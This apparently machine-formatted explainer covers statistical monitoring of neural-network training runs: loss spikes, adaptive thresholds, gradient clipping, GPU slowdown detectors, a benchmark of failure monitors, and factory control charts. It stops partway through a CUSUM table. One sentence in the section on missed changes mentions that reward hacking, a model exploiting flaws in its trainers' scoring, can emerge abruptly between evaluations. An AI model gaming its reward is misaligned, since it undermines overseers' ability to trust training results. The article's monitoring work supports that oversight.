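# Change-point and regime-switching statistics for monitoring AI training runs

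## What does a training run record, and what counts as a change in it?

Change-point detection uses statistics to find when a sequence of measurements starts to behave differently. Related methods, called regime-switching models, treat the sequence as the output of a system that moves between a few hidden states, and estimate which state it was in at each time. Engineers developed such methods to detect when a factory machine was drifting out of adjustment, economists to date breaks in growth or inflation, and seismologists to distinguish an arriving earthquake wave from background shaking. Training a neural network also produces a long sequence of measurements, and the people monitoring it want to know when something in the training has changed.

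### What the log holds

A training run adjusts, step by step, a network's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine what it computes. At each step, the training program takes a batch of data, measures how badly the network does on it, and nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the result slightly better. This measure is called the loss. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.5 nats means that the right token typically got a probability of about 8%.

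The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. Its length, the gradient norm, measures how steeply the loss on the current batch changes with the weights. The learning rate scales each update to the weights. It follows a schedule set before the run, with a short warmup from near zero and then either a slow decline along a cosine curve or a long constant stretch, usually followed by a decay.

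Each training step computes the loss and gradient norm, so programs can log them every time. Test scores take more work, because someone has to save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at one step, and run the test on it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports that the team's biggest model, with 375 billion parameters, trained for 450,000 steps of about 34 million tokens each. The team saved a checkpoint roughly every 250 steps but usually kept only those from every 5,000th step for evaluation. At that spacing, there are about 5,000 loss values and 168 billion tokens of training for each point on a test curve.

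One defect of the training loss is that every step uses different data. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, document a much smaller run of 80,957 steps in which the averaged training loss was 2.56 after 150 billion tokens, rose to 2.66 by 250 billion and returned to 2.56 by 300 billion. On a fixed set of held-out text, the loss fell throughout, from 2.65 to 2.61 to 2.60. They attribute the rise and fall in training loss to the varying mix of data. Anyone looking for changes in the training curve would have found a couple that did not reflect changes in the network.

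### Four shapes of change

A change point is a time when the statistical behaviour of a record changes. A regime is the stretch between two change points, where one set of parameters holds. In regime-switching models, a regime can also be a hidden state that the system leaves and later re-enters. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) use "regime" in roughly the first sense in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*. In their image classifiers, a tiny disturbance to the weights early in training leads to a quite different solution, while the same disturbance later makes little difference, so they call the first regime chaotic and the second stable.

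Real training records contain changes of at least four shapes, and the definition fits some of them better than others.

The most familiar change is the transient, called a loss spike when it appears in a loss curve. At one step of the *K2-Horizon* run, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07, and training then continued unaffected. The team estimates that this was about 15 times the usual fluctuation, which implies noise of around 0.012. A worse spike began at step 84,114, when the loss climbed from 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. Gradient norms tend to jump at the same moments. *Manacá-1B* (2026), a report on a small Portuguese language model, shows a norm near 0.10 for most of training, with a handful of jumps as high as 24.5, each coinciding with a brief loss spike. A one-step spike can be counted as two change points close together or as an outlier, depending on convention.

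A level shift is closer to the textbook change point. After 210,000 steps, the K2 Team replaced the mixture of training data and continued from the same weights. The loss averaged 0.88 over the 2,000 steps before the switch and 1.10 over the 100 steps after it. This is about as clean a change point as a training run offers, but the loss still drifted afterward, falling to 1.01 by step 50,000 of the new phase. The team also discarded the optimizer's internal state and restarted the learning rate from near zero at the switch, so the restart, rather than the new data, probably caused some of the initial jump.

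A training curve can also change slope, bending without a jump. In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained a 210-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate for 26,400 of its 33,000 steps, then lowered the rate to zero. Perplexity on held-out text (the exponential of the loss) fell steeply over that last fifth. The cause of such a bend can be hard to identify. *MiniLingua* (2025) attributes the sharp drop at the end of its run to better data introduced at that stage. That attribution looks too confident, because the learning rate was falling to zero over the same steps, and Dremov and colleagues got their drop without changing the data. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) is more careful about a similar drop, pointing out that the learning rate, data mix and context length all changed at once, so the curve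 cannot show how much each contributed.

The fourth shape is the gradual transition, in which the network acquires a skill over some stretch of training. The best-studied case is the induction head. An attention head is a component that lets a network draw on earlier tokens in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as one that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it, so that "A B … A" tends to continue with B. In the paper's models, these heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Over the same window, the gap between the loss on the 50th token of a text and the lower loss on the 500th grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and the training loss showed a small bump.

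*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) locates the change point in that window by fitting straight-line segments to a score of induction behaviour and taking the first bend as the onset. This gives a usable onset time but doesn't show how steep the following rise is. In the paper's experiments, shorter contexts made the rise later and flatter.

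Grokking, a late move from memorising to generalising, is a second standard case. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small network on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network answered the training half almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but it showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until about step 100,000 and approached perfect accuracy there only near step 1,000,000. This change is awkward to monitor because training accuracy reached its ceiling long before.

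The record and the network can each change without the other. New data changes the loss immediately, before the weights have changed, and grokking changes what the network can do while training accuracy stays the same. The word "transition" is best kept for changes in what the network computes or can do, though the literature doesn't use it consistently. *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines a "phase transition" by the shape of the curve, as a period containing an inflection in the loss that then persists.

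### What a missed change costs

Most obviously, a spike wastes computing time. The K2 Team rolled its largest run back to an older checkpoint 40 times. After the spike at step 84,114, training continued to step 84,547. The team then resumed from step 82,001, discarding about 2,500 steps, or 85 billion tokens. Only 433 of those steps came after the spike began, so a faster alarm could have saved at most about a sixth of them. The rest were lost because the team went back to an earlier checkpoint.

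Faults that do not crash a run can be worse. While developing their model, Donaghy and colleagues noticed the gradient norm rising slowly from about 116 billion tokens. They traced it to a bug in their low-precision attention code, which returned gradients of exactly zero for one of the three inputs to attention, while another parameter grew steadily to compensate. The bug was presumably there from the first step, so the change point, a change in the gradient norm's slope tens of thousands of steps into the run, marked when the symptom appeared rather than when the fault began.

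The third worry is that abilities or behaviours can appear between tests. Olsson and colleagues note that reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how its trainers score it, can emerge abruptly, and raise the possibility that other dangerous behaviour could too. Someone who has only test scores learns of such a change when the next checkpoint is evaluated, and evaluated checkpoints can be far apart. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) found that the share of attention heads fixed on the first token of the text rose from 7% to 70% between one model's sampled checkpoints at 117 and 264 billion tokens. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports that the public checkpoints of the Pythia models were too sparse to follow induction heads forming, so the researchers had to train a small model of their own with frequent checkpoints.

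Some rough arithmetic suggests how easily a large run could miss this particular transition. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula for the step at which induction heads appear,

$$U \approx \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}},$$

with *B* sequences per batch and *C* tokens per sequence. Putting in the 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens that the K2 Team used gives about step 100, before the first saved checkpoint. The formula comes from batches of at most 2 million tokens, and the K2 Team spent 4,500 steps on warmup, so the true step may well have been later. But it could be out by a factor of ten and the heads would still have formed long before step 5,000, the first checkpoint on the team's usual evaluation schedule.

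The loss is logged at every step, but it may not show sudden gains on particular skills. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that many such gains disappear in the average, because a sum of S-shaped curves with different timings looks smooth.

### Alarms, delays and the trade between them

Offline methods estimate when changes happened in a finished record, so a researcher can use them to reconstruct how a skill formed. An engineer deciding whether to stop a current run needs online methods, which raise an alarm while the record is still growing.

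An online detector can fail by raising a false alarm when nothing has changed, or by detecting a real change late. The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length (ARL), the mean number of observations before an alarm. When there is no change, the ARL is the mean time to a false alarm. Detection delay measures lateness as the time from the change to the alarm. Lead time is the time from the alarm to the event it warns of, such as a spike that ruins the run. A detector can have lead time only if some measurable quantity changes before the event.

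Fewer false alarms cost a longer delay, and a short calculation shows by how much. Suppose the noise in the loss has standard deviation σ and the level jumps by κ. Averaging the last *n* losses shrinks the noise to σ/√*n*. Let the alarm sound when this average stands *z* such units above the old level. With Gaussian noise the chance of that happening by accident is roughly e^(−*z*²/2), so holding false alarms to about one in γ observations requires *z*² ≈ 2 ln γ. A genuine jump clears the bar once κ√*n*/σ reaches *z*, which gives

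$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\kappa}\right)^{2}\ln\gamma .$$

The argument is crude, but it gives the right form for the delay. *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020) proves that a delay of order (σ²/κ²) log γ is achievable and that no method can do much better, apart from a logarithmic term.

When a jump is as large as the noise, a detector with an average run length of 1,000 steps between false alarms takes about 14 steps to detect it, and one with an average run length of 100,000 takes about 23. Over 450,000 steps, the first setting produces about 450 false alarms and the second four or five, so the reduction is worth the nine extra steps. For a jump a tenth the size of the noise, the delays grow to roughly 1,400 and 2,300 steps, so the same reduction in false alarms means training for about 900 more steps after something has gone wrong. The standard practice is to choose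 an acceptable average run length first and then make the delay as short as possible, which *Error Bounds and Applications for Stochastic Approximation with Non-Decaying Gain* (2020) compares to fixing the error rate of an ordinary significance test.

### A record with no change point

An artificial record is helpful because the right answer is known. Suppose one contains 10,000 logged losses that fall smoothly by 0.5 in total, with noise of standard deviation 0.03 and no change point. These proportions are realistic. In the run that Donaghy and colleagues released, the held-out loss fell from 3.09 at step 2,544 to 2.58 at the end, and logging every eighth step of that stretch would give about 9,800 values.

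The artificial curve falls by an average of 0.00005 from one logged loss to the next, which is a six-hundredth of the noise's standard deviation and too small to see. Over 600 losses, the fall adds up to one standard deviation. No single moment in the record differs from its neighbours, so a detector that reports any change point in it is wrong.

The classical methods of all three fields rest, to varying degrees, on three assumptions about a record:

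- The number of regimes is known: someone can tell the method in advance how many there are.
- Transitions are separable: each change is over before the next begins, so the record shows them one at a time.
- Each regime is stationary: between changes, the mean, the variance and the dependence of each value on earlier ones stay the same.

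## How are training runs watched today, and how well does it work?

The monitors used on real training runs are much simpler than the methods that rest on those three assumptions. Most compare the latest loss or gradient norm with a threshold that an engineer sets by hand or a program updates from recent values. These monitors can be used without specifying the number of regimes, but they work only if normal behaviour stays constant or changes slowly.

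### Fixed thresholds on the loss

*K2-V2* (2025), the K2 Team's report on an earlier model with 70 billion parameters, describes a monitor with two thresholds. At each step, the monitor checks the last *w* losses and flags an abnormal event if the smallest is above the lower threshold and the largest is above the higher one. The lower threshold screens out brief spikes, because a single loss below it prevents the alarm. The higher threshold screens out plateaus that are slightly raised but stable.

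The team ran this test at two sensitivities. With a short window and low thresholds, it only sent engineers a message. With a longer window and higher thresholds, it also restarted the job from the last checkpoint before the event. The team let training continue through narrow spikes, which usually correct themselves, but rolled back after wide ones because it had found that these sometimes hurt the model's later performance on other tasks.

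*K2-Horizon* reports the settings used for the successor. Every 30 minutes, a program read the last 35 minutes of losses. It restarted the run if it found ten consecutive losses above 0.97, with at least one above 1.2. It only sent a message if it found five consecutive losses above 0.95, with at least one above 0.99. Ten steps were enough to trigger a restart, but a spike that began just after a check could continue for half an hour before the program reacted.

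These values suit the end of the run's first phase, when the floor of 0.97 was more than seven standard deviations above the average loss of 0.88. After the planned data change, the normal loss settled at about 1.0 and was still 0.98 at the end of the second phase.

If nobody had adjusted the thresholds and the noise had stayed the same, over 99% of ten-step windows would have been entirely above the floor at a normal loss of 1.01. The restart rule's first condition would almost always have been met, so a single loss above 1.2 would have triggered a restart, which the floor was meant to prevent. The message-only test would have fired at practically every check. The K2 Team acknowledges that someone has to retune the thresholds whenever the loss range shifts. That was easy to foresee here because the team had planned the shift.

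Fixed thresholds can also end up too high. The flagship's last stage of mid-training, a shorter period on more carefully chosen data, began at a loss of about 0.45. With the old thresholds, the loss could have doubled without setting off either test.

A loss monitor also misses problems that don't affect the loss. During mid-training of the 3.7-billion-parameter model, scores fell at one checkpoint by about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro and about 15 on GSM8K, two standard tests, then recovered by the next checkpoint. The loss did not spike. A faulty evaluation could also have caused the dip, but monitoring only the loss would not have prompted anyone to check.

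### A baseline that follows the loss

To count spikes after the fact, both K2 reports use a score that adapts to the record. Let *y*ₜ be the loss at step *t* and *m*ₜ the median loss over a trailing window *W*(*t*) covering 1% of the run. The score is

$$z_t=\frac{y_t-m_t}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}_t},\qquad \mathrm{MAD}_t=\operatorname{median}_{s\in W(t)}\lvert y_s-m_s\rvert .$$

MAD stands for median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a loss from its baseline. For Gaussian noise, multiplying it by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation. Medians are useful here because a few huge losses hardly change them. An ordinary mean and standard deviation would increase with every spike, making the next one harder to detect. A spike episode starts when *z* exceeds 5 and ends when *z* has stayed below 2 for three steps.

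This score almost certainly raises no false alarms on the artificial record with no change point. Its window would hold 100 of the 10,000 losses, and the curve falls by a sixth of a standard deviation over that span, so the baseline stays close to the curve.

*K2-Horizon* applies the score to all six models. The counts below separate the accepted trajectory (the steps that led to the final model) from branches the team abandoned after resuming from a checkpoint. A rollback here means going back more than 250 steps, the usual interval between checkpoints.

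| Run | Steps | Episodes, accepted | Episodes, abandoned | Share of all episodes in first 40% of run | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 0.6M | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 1.1M | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 | 453 |
| 7B | 1.1M | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 1.1M | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36B | 1.1M | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 0.21M | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 | 4,217 |
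| 375B, phase 2 | 0.24M | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 | 3,761 |

If the losses were independent Gaussian noise around the baseline, *z* would exceed 5 about once in 3.5 million steps, or 0.3 times in a run of 1.1 million steps. The four runs of that length had between 30 and 403 accepted episodes. So the noise is not independent and Gaussian, and anyone who set the threshold from a Gaussian table would greatly overestimate the average run length.

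A tail slightly heavier than a Gaussian's is enough to produce counts like these, so the gap doesn't show that something happened to the network 403 times. Student's *t* distribution with ten degrees of freedom looks nearly Gaussian on a plot, yet independent draws from it would cross the same threshold about 225 times in 1.1 million steps, which is also the count for the 3.7B model.

Spike heights are better evidence. Half of those *t*-distributed crossings would peak below about 5.5, but in the first phase of the flagship run, the median episode peaked near 17 and the largest near 950. Most of the flagship's episodes were therefore probably real disturbances.

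Difficult batches of data can't be the whole explanation either. The 3.7B and 36B models saw the same batches at every step, but one had 225 accepted episodes and the other 30. The 7B and 32B models also saw the same batches as each other, but had 403 and 100 accepted episodes.

The number of spikes is a poor guide to how serious a run's problems are. The 3.7B run had more than twice as many accepted spike episodes as the 32B run, but it was rolled back only once, while the 32B run was rolled back 13 times. The figures for abandoned branches can also mislead, because they count a bad stretch again each time it is replayed. In the flagship run, 35 of the 40 rollbacks followed a spike episode.

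Spikes also don't arrive at a constant rate. In the K2-V2 run, the vast majority came in the first 40% of training. The K2 Team suspects that spikes were more evenly spread in its later runs because those runs held the learning rate at its peak. The 0.9B run fits this explanation. It was the only one of the six with a falling learning rate, and 91% of its episodes came early.

A trailing baseline can miss slow shifts because it moves with them. If the loss starts rising steadily by *r* per step, a median over the last *W* steps eventually trails it by *W*/2 steps, so the gap between them levels off at *rW*/2. With *W* = 11,000, as in the longer runs, the gap reaches five standard deviations of the noise only if the loss rises by at least one standard deviation every 1,100 steps.

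A steeper rise may trigger the score at first, but the score then adapts. The MAD measures these same gaps, so after about two windows of steady rise it is roughly as large as the gap. From then on, *z* stays near 0.67 (1/1.4826), however steep the rise. A sudden, lasting jump produces one long episode, which ends once more than half the window lies after the jump, even though the loss has not come back down.

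### Does the gradient norm give earlier warning?

The K2 Team also checked whether the gradient norm rises before a spike. It modelled the chance of a spike starting at a given step from the gradient norms of the preceding steps, controlling for the time since the last spike or restart and the number of recent spikes. When the log gradient norm over the previous ten steps was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in phase 1 and 1.8 times as high in phase 2. Rises 11 to 100 steps earlier added no measurable predictive value.

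This is too weak for an alarm. The accepted part of phase 1 had about one spike per 2,500 steps. A norm three standard deviations above average multiplies the odds that a spike begins at the next step by about seven, but the chance is still only about 1 in 370. The team also warns that a rise so close to the onset may be part of the spike.

The network's state can still be bad before any sign of it appears in the log. Late in phase 1, near step 199,555, the flagship's loss jumped from 0.9 to about 18, and the run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Six later attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked between that step and step 199,542. The spike disappeared only after engineers went back to step 196,000. New spikes soon appeared at later steps, and the run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got it past that stretch.

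The source of the run's vulnerability was presumably already in the checkpoint at step 199,500, at least 38 steps before the loss changed. Repeated restarts from one checkpoint can therefore point to a problem in the checkpoint itself. The K2 Team deliberately set no automatic limit on them, so that they would draw an engineer's attention to the checkpoint.

Tracking quantities other than the loss and gradient norm may give earlier warning of failure. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) study runs that look healthy for most of training and then fail without recovering. In one comparison, two 404-million-parameter models had nearly identical loss curves until the one with the higher learning rate stopped improving and got steadily worse.

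They trace such failures to rounding error in the output layer, which turns the network's internal state into a score for each possible next token. They measured this error by computing the scores at both low and high numerical precision and taking the difference. In small models trained at low precision, the error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure.

The choice of quantity matters because the overall size of the scores also grew before these failures, but it grew just as steadily in a high-precision run that stayed stable. An alarm on size alone would have been false in that run. Chen and colleagues suggest the rounding error as an explanation for the failures but don't report how often an alarm based on it would be wrong. In separate experiments on faster spikes, they found that skipping the batches that triggered a spike and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only postponed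 the next one. That fits the K2 Team's experience with checkpoints that kept failing.

### Correcting the step instead of raising an alarm

An engineer can do little with ten steps of notice, but a program inside the training loop can act within one step. The usual method is gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient whose norm exceeds a fixed limit, often 1.0. Like a fixed loss threshold, this limit becomes outdated as training proceeds. If typical norms fall from 0.8 to 0.2, a norm of 0.9 becomes highly unusual but is still not clipped.

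Kumar, Owen and colleagues (2025), in *ZClip*, replace the limit with an adaptive z-score. ZClip keeps a running mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the gradient norm *g*, updated at every step by

$$\mu_t=0.97\,\mu_{t-1}+0.03\,g_t,\qquad \sigma_t^2=0.97\,\sigma_{t-1}^2+0.03\,(g_t-\mu_t)^2 .$$

ZClip computes *z* = (*g* − *μ*)/*σ*, where *g* is the gradient norm and *μ* and *σ* are its running mean and standard deviation. If *z* is above 2.5, ZClip shrinks the gradient so that its norm becomes *μ* + (2.5²/*z*)*σ*. This shrinks the most extreme gradients the most. A norm 5 standard deviations above the mean is reduced to 1.25 above it, and one 25 above is reduced to 0.25 above. ZClip then updates its running averages with the reduced norm, so that one spike doesn't inflate the baseline.

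The weights of 0.97 and 0.03 give ZClip a memory of roughly 33 steps, compared with thousands for the K2 score. Its threshold of 2.5 is also much lower. Gaussian noise alone would exceed it about once in 160 steps, which is far too often for an alarm that stops a training run, but a false alarm in ZClip only makes one step somewhat too short.

In tests on a model with 1 billion parameters and a learning rate of 0.001, Kumar and colleagues counted 12 loss spikes without clipping, 6 with a fixed limit of 1.0 and none with ZClip. There were also none with AutoClip, an older method that sets its limit at a percentile of all past gradient norms, and its final test loss was close to ZClip's (2.20 against 2.18). Much of the benefit may therefore come from using any adaptive limit. At three times the learning rate, training with the fixed limit failed, with a final training loss of 5.14, while ZClip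 reached 2.14 with a slightly stricter threshold. Both failed at five times the original rate.

In that last case the gradient norm stayed high and ZClip clipped continuously. Its update rule helps explain why. After a lasting jump of more than about seven standard deviations, the clipped values are so close to the old mean that the mean barely rises. At the same time *σ* shrinks, so *z* grows and ZClip clips even harder. The trailing median has the opposite problem, because it eventually moves to any new level, which then counts as normal.

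The z-score assumes that gradient norms are Gaussian, which is only approximately true. Kumar and colleagues tested two stretches of 135 steps for normality. The test rejected normality for the early stretch and narrowly failed to reject it for the later one (p = 0.0508). ZClip can tolerate this because it needs a sensible scale for the norm rather than accurate tail probabilities.

### Machine timing

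The time each step takes is much easier to monitor than the loss. The loss falls as the network learns, but each step usually does about the same amount of arithmetic on the same machines, so its duration should stay nearly constant. A lasting increase in that duration is therefore close to a textbook change point.

One slow machine can slow a whole training run because the GPUs, the processors that do the training, have to wait for one another at every step. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the infrastructure company Lablup, cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs ran into hardware that had slowed down without failing. This delayed those jobs by about 35% on average. Lablup's engineers did not log step times on their own 504-GPU cluster, so they noticed slow machines only when one training session ran visibly slower than another.

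*ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Tencent has run for over six months on a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs. The system applies two tests to the series of step times. The first compares values within a sliding window to catch short bursts of slow steps. The second, a change-point test, scans the full series for a lasting increase. Together they label a job as stable, jittery, persistently slower, or both jittery and persistently slower. Further tests compare GPUs that should be doing identical work to find which is responsible.

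In a job on about 10,000 GPUs, the time per step rose from 30 seconds to over 90, and ARGUS raised an alert. The comparison between GPUs then identified eight whose computation took about 5.7 times the group average. Operators had at first blamed the network, and a separate monitoring system had reported a network port failure on one of the affected machines. Replacing the machines restored the speed. Narrowing the search to eight GPUs so quickly is more impressive than detecting a threefold slowdown, which is easy.

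The change-point test works less well when the workload varies. In a job that trained on images of different shapes, normal computation times varied by a factor of two to three. One GPU's slowest operations took 1.9 times as long as its neighbours', which is within that normal variation. All the GPUs synchronised at the end of each step, so their total times were nearly equal, at about 11.2 seconds. None of the automatic tests fired, and engineers found the fault only by inspecting detailed traces.

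Zhou and colleagues compare ARGUS with GREYHOUND, a 2025 system that also watches for slowdowns continuously and with low overhead. They say GREYHOUND can trace a slowdown to a machine or network link, but not to the specific GPU operation that slowed down. Case studies show that ARGUS can find real faults, but they can't be used to estimate its false-alarm rate.

Predicting outright hardware failures looks harder. *From Detection to Recovery* examines 751 machine metrics in the period before ten GPU failures and finds none that stood out consistently across types of failure. Ten failures are too few to rule out a useful combination of metrics.

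### A test on runs that failed

In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several monitors on the same runs. They drew 100 failed runs from public logs and matched each with two healthy runs from the same source to measure false alarms. The failures included losses that jumped and never recovered, collapsed rewards in reinforcement learning, numerical overflow, and blow-ups in KL divergence, which measures how far a model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model.

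One part of the test measured how well monitors separate failing runs from healthy ones at a given lead time. Each monitor received a stretch of log covering 10% of the run's planned length and ending 2%, 5% or 10% before the failure. The score is the AUROC, the probability that the monitor ranks a randomly chosen failing run above a randomly chosen healthy one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

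| Monitor | 2% ahead | 5% ahead | 10% ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (main metric only) | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Boosted trees | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| LC-PFN (curve forecaster) | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| NCPL (curve forecaster) | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

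The language models read the run's log, configuration and description. Boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, did about as well using only statistics of the curves. The two curve forecasters were no better than guessing, presumably because a method that extends a smooth curve is unlikely to predict a break in it.

Recent log data mattered most. Two of the language models scored 0.73 to 0.74 when given the latest 10% of the log, but only 0.53 to 0.56 when given the first 10% or just the configuration.

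The other part of the test was closer to real monitoring. Each monitor checked a run at up to four points, using everything logged so far, and could raise one alarm. Zhao and colleagues set the thresholds to allow one false alarm per five healthy runs. The last two columns below show the average share of a run's planned computing that would be saved or wasted if an alarm ended the run.

| Monitor | Failures caught (95% interval) | Saved per failed run | Lost per healthy run |
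|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-spike rule | 17% (10–25%) | 4% | 12% |
| Gradient-norm rule | 30% (21–39%) | 11% | 16% |
| Logistic regression | 35% (26–44%) | 9% | 8% |
| Boosted trees | 41% (32–51%) | 20% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% (14–30%) | 4% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29% (21–38%) | 7% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% (27–46%) | 7% | 15% |

The simple spike rule, which flags a loss some number of standard deviations above normal, caught 17% of failing runs. A random alarm with the same false-alarm rate would catch about 20%, so the rule did no better than chance. The test put the rule at a slight disadvantage, because many of the failures were collapsed rewards or KL blow-ups, which need not appear in the loss. Each run was also checked only four times, far less often than by a monitor that reads every step.

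A threshold on KL divergence did best, at 51%, but the researchers rightly set that result aside. They had used a KL criterion to label 38 of the 100 failures, which made the test partly circular.

Boosted trees did best among the rest, and their median alarm preceded the failure by 60% of the planned run length. An alarm that early probably means the trees were recognising types of run that tend to fail, rather than detecting the start of a particular failure. Even with boosted trees, stopping a run at every alarm would have wasted more computing than it saved in this sample. It would have saved the equivalent of 20 full runs across 100 failed runs, but wasted the equivalent of 34 across 200 healthy ones. Failures would have to make up about 46% of all runs for this policy to break even. The same monitor could still be worth having if its alarms only prompted an engineer to check the run,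 because false alarms would then do much less harm.

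## How do factory control charts detect a shift as it happens?

Even an alarm that only prompts an engineer to check a run needs a threshold. Statistical process control, which factories use to monitor production lines, sets that threshold from an acceptable rate of false alarms. The theory behind its control charts also gives the shortest detection delay possible at that rate.

### Learning what normal looks like

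Process control has two phases. In Phase I, engineers take measurements from the process, track down the cause of anything odd, and estimate the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of the remaining measurements. In Phase II, they compare each new measurement with those estimates. The standard recommendation for Phase I is 25 groups of four or five measurements, according to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*.

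For step times in a training run, a few hundred steps on machines known to be healthy could serve as the Phase I baseline. The loss has no obvious equivalent because it is supposed to fall. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) proposes control charts for language models already in use and notes that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for systems that learn or drift, a concern that also applies to a network in training.

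In the artificial record with no change point, the loss falls by one standard deviation every 600 readings, which makes a baseline hard to set. A baseline averaged over the last *m* readings has a random error of about σ/√*m*, plus an error of *m*σ/1,200 because it lags behind the falling loss. The combined error is smallest at about 90 readings, where the baseline is still off by about 0.13σ when Phase II begins. Without updates, the baseline would be three standard deviations above the loss about 1,800 readings later, so a real rise of that size would look normal.

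If an earlier run with the same settings exists, it could supply a baseline that falls along with the loss. Whichever run the baseline comes from, someone has to be confident that the run was working properly during that period. The attention bug that Donaghy and colleagues found was presumably there from the first step, so any baseline taken from that run would have included its effects as part of normal behavior.

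### The Shewhart chart

Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs invented control charts in the 1920s and described the method in a 1931 book. His chart standardises each reading, *y* = (*x* − μ₀)/σ₀, and raises an alarm if *y* is above 3 or below −3. A Gaussian reading falls outside those limits by chance with probability 0.0027, so the average run length with no change present is 1/0.0027, or about 370 readings. At one measurement every 15 minutes, that means a false alarm about every four days, which a factory can tolerate. A training run of 1.1 million steps, with one reading per step, would have roughly 3,000 false alarms.

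The K2 spike score and ZClip are essentially Shewhart charts with a moving centre line, since both compare only the newest reading with a limit. The K2 Team's restart rule, which needs ten high losses in a row, resembles the rules that factories sometimes add to these charts, such as an alarm after seven consecutive readings on the same side of the mean. Adding such rules helps a chart detect smaller shifts but makes false alarms much more frequent.

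A plain Shewhart chart uses only the latest reading. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), describes this as "information loss". It also notes that, at a given false-alarm rate, no other rule has a better chance of detecting a change on the very reading where it occurs. The chart therefore works well for large spikes but poorly for small shifts that persist, because each reading on its own looks ordinary.

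### CUSUM

The British statistician E. S. Page published a remedy in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart. It adds up the evidence from successive readings and starts again from zero whenever the total turns negative. The evidence in one reading is its log-likelihood ratio, ℓ = ln(*f*₁/*f*₀), where *f*₀ and *f*₁ are the probability densities of that reading before and after the change. The running total is

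$$W_n=\max(0,\;W_{n-1}+\ell_n),\qquad W_0=0,$$

and the alarm sounds when it reaches a threshold. Before a change, ℓ is negative on average, so the total stays near zero. After the change, ℓ is positive on average, so the total climbs. Without the restart at zero, a long normal period would build up a large negative balance, and a real shift would have to cancel it before anyone noticed.

For Gaussian readings whose mean rises by δ standard deviations, ℓ works out as δ(*y* − δ/2). Dividing through by δ gives the form that factories use:

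$$C_n=\max(0,\;C_{n-1}+y_n-k),\qquad k=\delta/2,$$

with an alarm when *C* exceeds *h*. A second sum, with the sign of *y* reversed, detects falls. Choosing *k* means choosing the size of shift to look for, and the common default of *k* = 0.5 targets a shift of one standard deviation.

A short example in the textbook chapter uses seven values drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 5, then eight more drawn after the mean has risen to about 56.5, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations. The table shows the upper CUSUM with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5. Its last column is a weighted average explained below.

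| Reading | Value | *y* | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.2 | −1.96 | 0.00 | −0.39 |
| 2 | 56.2 | 1.24 | 0.74 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 51.2 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 60.7 | 2.14 | 2.13 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 45.2 | −0.95 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 49.8 | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 8 (mean has risen) | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 | 0.54 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 | 1.02 |
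| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 | 1.05 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 | 1.12 |

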